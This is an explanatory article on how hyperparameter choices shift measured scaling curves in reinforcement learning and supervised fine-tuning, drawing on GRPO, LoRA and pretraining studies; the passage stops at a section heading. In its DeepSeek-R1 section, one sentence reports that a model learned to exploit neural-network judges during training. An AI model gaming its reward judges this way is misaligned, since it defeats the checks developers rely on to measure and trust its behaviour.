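# How Hyperparameters Change Scaling Measurements in Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning

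## How hyperparameters enter a measured scaling curve

A scaling curve is a fitted function that gives a machine-learning model's performance as compute, data or model size grows. Researchers fit the curve to the results of several small training runs, then use it to predict the performance of a run ten or a hundred times larger. The practice is best established in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. AI laboratories now want to make similar predictions for the later stages of fine-tuning, in which the model trains on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts.

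Each point on a measured scaling curve comes from a training run, and each run needs hyperparameters. These are settings that someone chooses before training, rather than values the model learns from data. One example is how large each adjustment to the model should be. The hyperparameters, algorithm, data and numerical precision together make up the recipe. Changing the recipe moves the points, and therefore the fitted curve. Each curve therefore describes one recipe, and it is a mistake to read it as a fact about reinforcement learning in general.

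### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one formula. It takes the change in the model's weights that would make a token more probable and multiplies it by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token of the example answer. In reinforcement learning, it depends on the score, and a negative coefficient makes the token less probable.

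A computer can score answers in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known case. The model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format so that a program could compare it with the known solution, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. The developers avoided using neural networks as judges because the model learned to exploit them in large runs. Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy measurements like these, plotted against compute, provide the data for a scaling curve.

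### One GRPO update

DeepSeek trained that model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Most of the language-model studies in later sections use GRPO or a close relative.

An update begins with sampling. The model writes a group of answers to one question, 16 of them in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The checker then scores the rollouts, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Next comes the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than its companions:

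advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced along with the rest. If only one rollout is correct, its advantage is +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. When all 16 rollouts are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

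Clipping then limits how far one batch of rollouts can push the model. For each token the algorithm takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. It maximizes

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 earns nothing more once it passes 0.12. With a negative advantage the downward push stops at 0.08. The limit matters only if the weights have changed since sampling. *DeepSeekMath* took a single update per round of sampling, so ρ stayed at 1. *DeepSeek-R1* generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 portions and took a step on each, so the last step relied on rollouts from a model 15 updates old.

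The last part is the step itself, in which an optimizer changes the weights, and the cycle starts again with new questions.

Several settings in this procedure recur in the later cases. The learning rate scales the size of each step. If it is too low, training wastes compute on small steps, and if it is too high, updates overshoot and can wreck the model. The batch size is the number of examples averaged in one update. Larger batches give a steadier direction but fewer steps for the same compute. (Pretraining studies count batches in tokens and reinforcement-learning studies usually count them in rollouts or prompts, so the raw numbers are rarely comparable.) Group size is the number of rollouts per prompt in one update. GRPO needs a fairly large group because it scores each rollout only relative to the others for the same prompt. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail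 all 16 attempts in 44% of groups, but all 64 attempts in only 4%.

The KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, discourages the trained model from drifting away from a reference model, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the reference gives a token twice the probability that the trained model does, GRPO's estimate of the drift is 2 − ln 2 − 1, or about 0.31. The weighted penalty is then about 0.012 at β = 0.04 and 0.0003 at β = 0.001. How far the model can drift over a whole run also depends on whether the reference is updated. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced its reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps.

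DeepSeek used GRPO in both *DeepSeekMath* and the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero about a year later, but with very different hyperparameters. The learning rate rose from 1e-6 to 3e-6, the KL coefficient β fell from 0.04 to 0.001, the group size fell from 64 to 16, and the batch size fell from 1,024 to 512. There is little reason to expect one scaling curve to fit both runs.

### The curves that researchers fit

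Pretraining studies mostly use a power law with a floor. If L is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and C the compute, the curve is

L(C) = E + k / C^a

E is the floor, the error that remains no matter how much compute is used. The constant k sets how far above the floor the curve sits, and the exponent a sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows. With a = 0.3, ten times the compute halves the gap. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form as a baseline for runs that keep a constant ratio of training tokens to model parameters. For a quantity that should go up, such as accuracy, the curve rises toward a ceiling A: R(C) = A − D / C^B.

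Reinforcement-learning studies of language models often use an S-shaped saturating curve instead, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made standard:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is usually the pass rate, the share of sampled attempts that are correct, on a held-out validation set of problems that come from the same source as the training prompts but are not used in training. R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches at unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, since setting C = C_mid makes the denominator 2. Doubling C_mid while leaving the other parameters unchanged doubles the compute needed to reach any score between R0 and A.

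B controls the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of a run's total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 9 times as much for B = 2 and 81 times as much for B = 1. C_mid and B together describe efficiency and do not determine the level at which the run plateaus.

When C is much larger than C_mid, the saturating curve is approximately A − D / C^B with D = (A − R0) × C_mid^B, which is the power law with a ceiling. The two forms differ at lower compute, and researchers dispute which one gives the more trustworthy estimate of A.

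### Two recipes that change places

This invented example shows how the parameters affect a comparison between two recipes that start from the same model, with R0 = 0.30. Recipe P has A = 0.55, B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Recipe Q has A = 0.65, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, recipe P | Pass rate, recipe Q |
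|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.315 | 0.332 |
| 2,000 | 0.425 | 0.400 |
| 4,000 | 0.500 | 0.456 |
| 11,260 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| 45,000 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| 100,000 | 0.550 | 0.633 |

Q leads below about 1,240 GPU-hours, P leads from there to a little above 11,000, and Q leads again after that. A team that compares the recipes only at 4,000 GPU-hours will probably drop Q, because P is ahead there by more than four percentage points, but by 45,000 Q leads by more than six.

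The team might have predicted this at 4,000 GPU-hours by fitting both curves and comparing the values of A. But at that point P has made 80% of its total gain and Q only 44%, so the estimate of Q's ceiling is an extrapolation, and a small error in the early points can change it a lot.

Khatri and colleagues advise raising the ceiling first and improving efficiency afterwards. This is good advice for a team with a very large budget, but P is the better recipe for a team limited to 8,000 GPU-hours.

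### Four ways a setting distorts the measurement

Now suppose that P and Q differ in one hyperparameter, and that a researcher has run only P. The published curve levels off at 0.55, and readers conclude that reinforcement learning cannot improve this model further. They cannot tell from the data that the hyperparameter setting changed the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues report a real case, in which the fitted A rose to a best value and then fell as the upper clipping bound of a GRPO-style loss was increased. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a looser example. At step 8,200, its developers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy jumped markedly as a result. A curve fitted to the steps before the jump would presumably have underestimated the ceiling.

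Other settings change only how fast a recipe approaches its ceiling. A hypothetical second recipe with the same ceiling and steepness as recipe P, but a C_mid of 4,000, would score 0.35 at 2,000 GPU-hours against P's 0.425, which looks like a serious defect. At 40,000 GPU-hours the gap would be about 0.002. A short experiment therefore exaggerates how much such a setting affects the final result. The setting still matters when compute is limited, because the second recipe needs twice as much compute as P to reach any given score.

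Long runs can also become unstable. The score climbs smoothly for a while, then stalls or collapses, so the fitted ceiling describes a run that the recipe cannot complete. The starting recipe of Khatri and colleagues broke down beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of rollouts hit the length limit before the model had finished. A curve fitted to the first 3,000 GPU-hours would have used clean data but missed the coming breakdown. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, setting the clipping bound too high may also destabilize training, while setting it too low discards the learning signal from many tokens and hurts performance.

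The remaining distortion arises when a setting suits one scale and not another. It is the hardest to spot because every run in the series may look healthy. Take a power law in which the gap to the floor is 0.40 at the smallest scale and 0.10 at a hundred times the compute. The exponent is 0.30, and another factor of 100 should bring the gap to 0.025. Suppose the learning rate suits the large model but leaves the small model's gap 20% larger than it could be, at 0.48. The fitted exponent rises to 0.34, and the predicted gap falls to 0.021. If the setting instead suits the small model and makes the large model's gap 20% larger, the exponent falls to 0.26 and the predicted gap rises to 0.036. The usual practice of tuning on small models and reusing the settings on larger ones risks this second error, which makes scaling look less beneficial than it is. With more points on the curve, poor tuning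 of the large model may also make the fitted floor too high.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traces a well-known disagreement about pretraining to a distorted slope of this sort. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.88, and developers relied on this work to choose the size of GPT-3. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported C^0.5. Porian's group trained more than 900 models, reproduced an exponent of about 0.85, and then made corrections one at a time.

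Counting the compute of the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. This fixed an accounting error and involved no hyperparameter. The next correction was to warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's group had used the same long warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens in the reproduction. For the small models, this was at least as long as the best complete run, so they needed extra data to finish the warmup. Scaling the warmup to model size lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning rate's later decline to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57, although Hoffmann's group had suspected that a mismatch between the two was a main cause of the disagreement. Finally, Porian and colleagues dropped the decline and chose the learning rate, batch size and one optimizer constant for each model size, which gave exponents of 0.50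 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other.

Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.70 instead of 0.50 makes the recommended model four times bigger. Shorter warmup and better-chosen settings lowered the loss a great deal at small scale and only slightly at large scale, which explains the change in the exponent. These were pretraining runs on models below a billion parameters, and the exponent describes the best model size, so the numbers do not carry over to reinforcement learning. The same mechanism should still apply there when one group of settings is used for runs of very different sizes.

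### The cost of tuning at every scale

The obvious remedy is to find the best settings separately at each scale. A modest search might try five learning rates and four batch sizes, repeating each combination three times to average out random variation, for a total of 60 runs per scale. For a small agent that learns a simulated control task or a simple game, a run might take one GPU-hour. A search at six scales would then take 360 GPU-hours, which is fifteen days on one GPU or about four hours on a hundred. Researchers studying small agents can therefore compare scales using the best settings found for each.

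The longer comparison runs in Khatri and colleagues' study of language models took 16,000 GPU-hours each, or more than eight days on 80 GPUs. Sixty such runs at one scale would take 960,000 GPU-hours, while the whole study used a little over 400,000.

Language-model researchers tune on small models and extrapolate the settings to larger ones. Porian and colleagues searched on models of 5 to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the best learning rate and batch size, and applied those laws to models of up to 901 million. Even this partial search used about as much compute as the scaling experiment itself. Videau and colleagues trained 134 combinations of model size and data and took both settings from a published rule, reasoning that near-optimal values would keep bad tuning from distorting the fit. On interpolated points, their new formula misses the true loss by 0.33% on average and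 the standard one by 0.81%. If the rule raised the loss of models at one end of the range by half a percent, that error would be about as large as the difference between the formulas.

Rules of this kind are themselves scaling curves, with the same weaknesses. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) predicted its learning rate and batch size from models of roughly 5 and 10 billion parameters. The prediction changed substantially with the text used to measure the loss and with the formula fitted. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, the predicted learning rate was also higher than the one from the formula for Laguna, another language model trained with the same optimizer, even after Laguna's rate was roughly doubled to allow for a different schedule. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) reports that earlier studies typically find that the best batch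 size grows with the amount of data, but disagree about whether the best learning rate falls or rises. A team that borrows the wrong rule will drift further from good settings as its runs get larger, which will distort the slope it fits.

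## Learning rate and batch size in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining or reinforcement learning. A run may last a few hundred steps on a few thousand examples, so a research group can tune hyperparameters separately for several model sizes. But an early scaling law for fine-tuning is based on runs with hyperparameters tuned at a single size.

### A joint law for model size and data

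In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with methods that train fewer parameters, mainly low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and adds a correction γBA to each weight matrix, where B and A are thin trainable matrices and γ is a fixed multiplier. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-4 correction to it has about 33,000 trainable parameters.

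For each method they fitted

L(N, D) = E + k / (N^a × D^b)

where N is the number of model parameters, D the number of fine-tuning examples and E the floor. Because the two terms multiply, doubling the data removes the same fraction of the gap to the floor at every model size. For full fine-tuning on English–German translation the exponents were a = 0.52 and b = 0.15, so a model twice as large closes 30% of the gap and twice the data closes 10%. For LoRA they were 0.36 and 0.081, or 22% and 5%.

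The evidence for multiplying the terms rather than adding them is fairly weak. When model size varied, the multiplicative formula had an average error of 0.0048 on held-out English–German results, compared with 0.0079 for a formula that adds separate terms for size and data. On summarization, the additive formula was slightly more accurate. The two data exponents also come from different dataset sizes, up to 100,000 examples for LoRA and 100,000 or more for full fine-tuning.

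Zhang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size on the 1-billion-parameter model only, then used those settings at every size. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128 for full fine-tuning, and 0.01 and 16 for LoRA. If those settings suit the small model better than the large ones, the fitted size exponent comes out too low. The 16-billion-parameter model's LoRA result for English–Chinese was far from the predicted value. The researchers attribute this to an unstable pretraining run and the small number of sizes in the fit. Both explanations are plausible, but a badly chosen learning rate would produce the same kind of error.

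### A sweep over nine models

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the best settings change. They used six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three Llama models from 1 to 8 billion, and four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Every run made one pass over 5,000 examples. For LoRA, at rank 64, they crossed five learning rates between 3e-5 and 3e-3 with batch sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64. For full fine-tuning, they crossed four learning rates between 3e-6 and 1e-4 with batch sizes of 16 and 64. Neighbouring learning rates were about a factor of three apart. Across all models and datasets, there were 1,008 runs.

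They described the best rate with a power law in hidden size, the number of values that represent each token inside the model (its width):

learning rate = C × M × (2000 / hidden size)^(p + q)

For full fine-tuning, M is 1 and q is 0, while LoRA has its own values for both. A positive exponent means wider models need smaller steps. The formula and the method of fitting it come from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an earlier study of LoRA by the AI company Thinking Machines.

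O'Neill and colleagues scored each candidate law by the loss that its predicted learning rates would produce. The more obvious method is to run a regression through each model's best rate from the grid, but loss changes very little near the optimum, so which of two neighbouring rates comes out best is partly luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 0.506 at a rate of 3e-4, 0.500 at 1e-3 and 0.530 at 3e-3. A law that predicts 6e-4 is 40% below the best rate, but interpolating between the measured points gives a loss of about 0.5025 there, an increase of only 0.0025. Predicting 1.7e-3, which is too high by the same ratio, would increase the loss by nearly six times as much.

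For LoRA, the best learning rate stayed at about 0.001 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the fitted exponent was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both model families. For full fine-tuning, the best rate was near 0.00003, some 33 times lower. The exponent there was much less certain, at 0.27 for Qwen3 (95% interval 0 to 0.75) and 0.00 for Llama (0 to 0.97).

Using a learning rate of 0.001 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate separately for each case. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and 0.01 nats corresponds to a difference of about 1% in the probability that the model gives each correct token. At a batch size of 16, the fixed rates raised the loss by 0.0008 nats on average for LoRA and 0.0048 for full fine-tuning.

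The learning rate of 0.001 is close to one at which some runs failed. O'Neill and colleagues kept a run only if it ended with a lower validation loss than the original pretrained model. All 38 runs that failed this test were LoRA runs at 0.003, including all 16 of the largest Llama model's runs at that rate. They also report that learning rate and batch size each explain at most 7% of the variation in final loss, while the choice of dataset explains 56% to 87%. These percentages exclude the failed runs, where the learning rate did the most damage.

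The main sweep decayed the learning rate along a cosine curve. On Qwen3-8B, using a constant rate instead raised the loss by 0.045 nats on average at 0.001 but lowered it slightly at 0.0001. The optimal learning rate for full fine-tuning varied with the dataset, differing by about a factor of two between the datasets with the fewest and most tokens per example.

### Small losses that change an exponent

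A penalty of 0.005 nats can distort a scaling curve, even though it hardly matters to someone who wants a working model. O'Neill and colleagues fitted L(N) = E + k / N^a to the six Qwen3 models using the fixed learning rates, then refitted the exponent using the best rate on the grid for each model.

| Dataset | LoRA, fixed rate | LoRA, best rate | Full fine-tuning, fixed rate | Full fine-tuning, best rate |
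|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Leasing | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Support | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Docs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

At the fixed rates, full fine-tuning seems to gain more from model size than LoRA does, and the study reports this as a finding. With the best rates, the difference remains clear only on the leasing data and disappears on the support data. Because the support exponent falls from 0.51 to 0.33, O'Neill and colleagues treat the full fine-tuning exponents only as ranges. Each fit also has only six points, which leaves wide intervals (0.34 to 0.89 for the 0.51 exponent), so the table provides little evidence that full fine-tuning has a steeper slope at all.

 

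The same experiments partly test the joint law. Tripling the number of fresh examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered LoRA's loss by about 20% on the leasing data and 8% on the security data, and these percentages were nearly the same at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. A multiplicative law implies roughly this consistency across model sizes. But the gain depends so much on the dataset that a data exponent measured on one task is a poor estimate of the exponent for another.

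### Batch size

With the number of examples fixed, smaller batches reached lower loss because they allow more updates (625 steps at a batch size of 8, compared with 78 at 64). One pass over the data took about the same time with small and large batches (within 10%), since larger batches take longer per step. O'Neill and colleagues therefore don't recommend a single batch size. They treat the choice as a tradeoff between loss and the number of optimizer steps, and memory limits how large the batch can be.

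In the Baseten sweep, the best learning rate barely depended on batch size. It rose by about 17% per doubling of the batch in the smaller Qwen3 models and did not rise in Llama. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger link in *Learning Rate Matters*. When they trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with LoRA, the best rate rose more than fivefold, from 2e-4 at a batch size of 16 to 1.1e-3 at 128. They used a finer grid, with four rates per factor of ten. In the Baseten sweep, the next rate above 0.001 was 0.003, where the larger models began to fail, so a moderate increase would have been hard to detect. The studies also differ in task, data volume and adapter scaling, and neither result shows how the best rate would change with batch size in the other's setting.

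Batch size can also tilt a comparison between methods. Thinking Machines trained on a 10,000-example reasoning dataset and found that LoRA's loss rose faster than full fine-tuning's as the batch grew, whatever the rank. Both methods did best at small batches, so a comparison at a large batch shows LoRA at a disadvantage that a user could avoid. (Reinforcement learning changes the problem, since there the batch also determines how much data the model must generate.)

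### Tests on held-out models and data

A learning-rate law fitted to Qwen3 and applied to Llama, or the reverse, gave a loss within 0.004 nats of that from a law fitted to the target family. When O'Neill and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, the median error in the predicted learning rate was zero, but about one prediction in ten was off by at least one step on their grid, a factor of three.

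They also tried the rates on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, 0.001 was the best LoRA rate in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. The law for full fine-tuning predicted 3.8e-5, and the best rate on the grid was 3e-5 in six of eight cases. This is good evidence that the rule carries over to another architecture, but it doesn't test the rule at greater width, because the model's hidden size is 2,048, the same as Qwen3-1.7B's.

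For the models with 80 billion and 235 billion parameters, they ran LoRA only at the default settings. The runs trained well, but without a learning-rate sweep nobody can tell whether another rate would have done better. On the 80-billion-parameter model, they first ran full fine-tuning at 1e-4, 2.6 times the rate their rule gives. Full fine-tuning came within 0.003 nats of LoRA only after they lowered the rate to 4e-5.

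All these optima are for validation loss. For a fixed model, dataset and method, runs with lower loss tended to score higher on the customers' own evaluations, with rank correlations between loss and score of −0.38 to −0.88. This relation did not hold reliably across model families. On some tasks, Llama had lower loss than a Qwen3 model of similar size but produced worse answers.

### Why width ought to matter

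There is a theoretical reason to expect larger models to need lower learning rates. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) ask how large a step can be before it changes a layer's output too much, and how small it can be before the layer stops learning.

In full fine-tuning, an optimizer such as Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. Each output of a layer sums contributions from n inputs, where n is the width, and the small weight changes push the output in the same direction, so it shifts by about η × n. To keep that shift constant as models widen, η has to fall in proportion to 1/n.

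LoRA passes its input through A and then through B. In the standard setup A starts with random values and B with zeros. After a few steps the outputs of A have shifted by about η × n, for the same reason as before, and the entries of B have moved by about η. B adds up r such outputs, so the correction as a whole changes by about

γ × r × η × (η × n) = γ r n η²

Most implementations set γ = α/r with a constant α, which cancels the rank and leaves α n η². This product stays constant if the learning rate η falls as 1/√n, where n is the width. Doubling the width should then halve the best learning rate for full fine-tuning but lower LoRA's by only 29%.

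The measured optimal learning rates change less than the theory predicts. From Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B, the hidden size rises from 2,048 to 5,120, so the theory predicts that the optimal learning rate drops 2.5-fold for full fine-tuning and 1.6-fold for LoRA. Both drops are smaller than one step on the Baseten grid. A flat LoRA optimum over this range is therefore weak evidence against a square-root law, and extrapolating a learning rate of 0.001 to a much wider model would be risky. The evidence against the theory is somewhat stronger for full fine-tuning, because both fitted intervals lie below the predicted exponent of 1, though Llama's does so only barely.

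The sweep agrees with the theory on stability. Larger models failed first at a learning rate of 0.003, even though their best rate was not visibly different from that of smaller models. Chen and colleagues saw a similarly narrow margin on Llama-3.2-1B with γ = 1/r, where training diverged at a rate slightly above the best one. Their derivation assumes a single trainable layer, a single training example and updates that use only the sign of the gradient, so it may well miss effects that matter in a real run.

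Thinking Machines had tried a different theoretical argument, which predicted that the best LoRA learning rate would be hidden size / (2α) times the best rate for full fine-tuning. With their α of 32, the predicted ratio is 32 at a width of 2,048 and 80 at a width of 5,120. Their sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models contradicted this, with a fitted ratio of 9.8 and best rates that changed with width in the same way for both methods. They say they have no adequate explanation.

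The Thinking Machines ratio of 10 and the Baseten ratio of 33 are also only one grid step apart, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Run length could explain some of the difference. LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, and LoRA learns slowly until B has grown, which favours a higher learning rate in short runs. Thinking Machines suggest a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps, and the Baseten runs at a batch size of 64 lasted only 78 steps.

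The derivation also casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that raising LoRA's rank from 4 to 128 had almost no effect, with exponents between −0.002 and 0.004. Their formula has no multiplier that shrinks with rank, so γ = 1, and the best learning rate should fall as 1/√r, or nearly sixfold over that range. They report one LoRA learning rate for all ranks, so their high-rank adapters probably trained with steps that were too large, which could have hidden a real benefit from higher rank. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately at each rank from 4 to 256, accuracy rose with rank.

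### False rankings among LoRA variants

Since 2021, researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, often reporting large gains. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. Only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

They then tested nine variants against ordinary LoRA. One of them, PiSSA, starts the adapter from the dominant directions of the pretrained weight matrix instead of from random values and zeros. These are its accuracies on mathematics, in percent, for Gemma-3-1B at a batch size of 64 and rank 128:

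| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 2e-4 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 3.6e-4 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| 6.3e-4 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 1.1e-3 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

A team that ran both methods at a learning rate of 2e-4 would conclude that PiSSA was three percentage points better, while at 1.1e-3 it would conclude that PiSSA was more than four points worse. With each method at its own best learning rate, the scores are 20.7 and 20.5. The standard deviation over three runs is about 0.8, so this gap is within the variation between runs.

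The other comparisons gave similar results. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods peaked within 0.84 points of one another. With four of the variants, the spread was 0.43 points on mathematics and 1.75 on programming for Llama-2-7B, and 1.81 on mathematics for Llama-2-13B. Some differences remain, such as PiSSA trailing at low rank and leading slightly at high rank, but they are much smaller than the gains reported in the original papers.

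The best learning rates differ because the methods start from different places. If the loss near the starting point is roughly quadratic with curvature λ, training diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/λ, so higher curvature calls for a lower rate. Lee and colleagues found that the curvature at PiSSA's starting point was about ten times LoRA's, and PiSSA needed a rate about ten times lower. For two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, the curvature was up to 100 times higher but the best rate was only 18 times lower, so curvature predicts which method needs a lower rate but only roughly how much lower.

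They kept the learning-rate schedule and the placement of the adapters fixed, and tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. They also point to one variant they did not test, LoRA-One, whose developers did sweep the learning rate and still reported a gain of about 2%. A variant may have other merits, such as preserving more of what the model knew before.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

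The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is more prone to this error because the two methods need such different learning rates. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide for users of its training service, warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA.

Thinking Machines ran a separate sweep for each condition and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if the adapters covered all the layers. On larger datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. In the Baseten study, full fine-tuning had the same or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model.

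*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how a preset learning rate can produce a larger gap. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to classify user prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 random seeds for each method. They followed the usual rule of setting LoRA's rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning's, with 2e-4 for LoRA and 2e-5 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, a difference of 2.06 points (90% interval 1.17 to 2.95).

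They then trained both methods at six rates, from one eighth to five times the preset value, and compared the results on separate validation data. Each did best at a quarter of its preset rate. LoRA at its preset rate was 3.4 points below its best, and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points below. The tenfold ratio was therefore right, but both preset rates were too high. This reduced LoRA's accuracy far more because LoRA gets worse quickly at high rates. At five times the preset value, its accuracy fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%.

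The ranking did not hold after tuning. In 15 new runs per method at the selected learning rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The 90% interval for the difference lay well within the two-point margin that Alderete and colleagues had set in advance for equivalence. LoRA's 0.3-point lead means little, particularly since full fine-tuning scored half a point lower at its tuned rate than at its preset one, presumably because of noise in the selection.

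LoRA's best learning rate in the safety experiment, 5e-5, is 20 times lower than the 0.001 in the Baseten study. Much of that difference comes from the adapter's multiplier, γ. The size of the first updates depends on η × γ × r, where η is the learning rate and r is the rank, and γ × r was 256 in the safety experiment and 32 in the Baseten study. Assuming the same initialization, equal learning rates would therefore make the first updates eight times larger in the safety experiment. That leaves a factor of 2.5 for differences in model, task and schedule. Other researchers can make little use of a LoRA learning rate reported without its α, rank and scaling convention.

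Alderete and colleagues tuned the learning rates only for their encoder, a model that reads the whole prompt and outputs a label. They also trained a decoder, which generates text one token at a time. At the preset rates, full fine-tuning of the decoder beat LoRA by 2.7 points. Training the LoRA decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict added 4.0 points and closed that gap. A content-free sentence of the same length did not help, so the content of the reason seems to matter. But if the preset rate was also too high for the decoder, part of the original gap, and perhaps part of the gain from writing reasons, may come from the learning rate.

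## Hyperparameter rules in value-based deep reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples collected before training starts. In value-based reinforcement learning, an agent, such as one learning to walk in a simulator, collects its own data during training and can train on each piece many times. The amount of reuse is an extra hyperparameter, and the best batch size and learning rate both depend on it.

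### Learning from stored experience

A value-based agent learns to predict future reward. Its main network, the critic, takes a state s and an action a and outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting slightly less. Nobody can supply the correct total in advance, so training pulls the estimate towards a target that includes one of the network's own later predictions:

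target = r + γ × Q′(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step just taken, s′ is the state it led to, a′ is the action the agent would choose there, and γ is a discount just below 1. Q′ is a copy of the critic that lags slightly behind it. The squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Using a network's own predictions as targets is called bootstrapping, and it passes on the network's mistakes. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the copy predicts 50 where the true value is 40, the target is 50.5 instead of 40.6, and the critic learns nearly the same error for the earlier state.

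The agent stores every environment step in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it. The updates-to-data ratio, σ, is the number of gradient updates per new environment step. With a batch size of B, the agent draws σ × B stored steps for each new one, so it trains on each step about σ × B times over a whole run. With a batch size of 256, that is 256 times at σ = 1 and 2,048 times at σ = 8.

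*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a high ratio calls for smaller batches, to keep the critic from fitting the stored data too closely. Older versions of the agent collected most of that data, so a critic that overfits it makes worse predictions about the states the current agent visits. A high ratio also means many more updates towards targets that keep changing. With a high learning rate, the weights grow large and the network loses some of its ability to fit later targets, which is called plasticity loss. A lower learning rate counteracts this problem.

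They checked this on simulated control tasks by comparing the TD error on stored data with the error on the 16 newest steps. The gap widened as the ratio rose, and smaller batches narrowed it. The researchers couldn't determine the size of the adjustment from these measurements because they were too noisy, so they had to use grid search.

### The rules for batch size and learning rate

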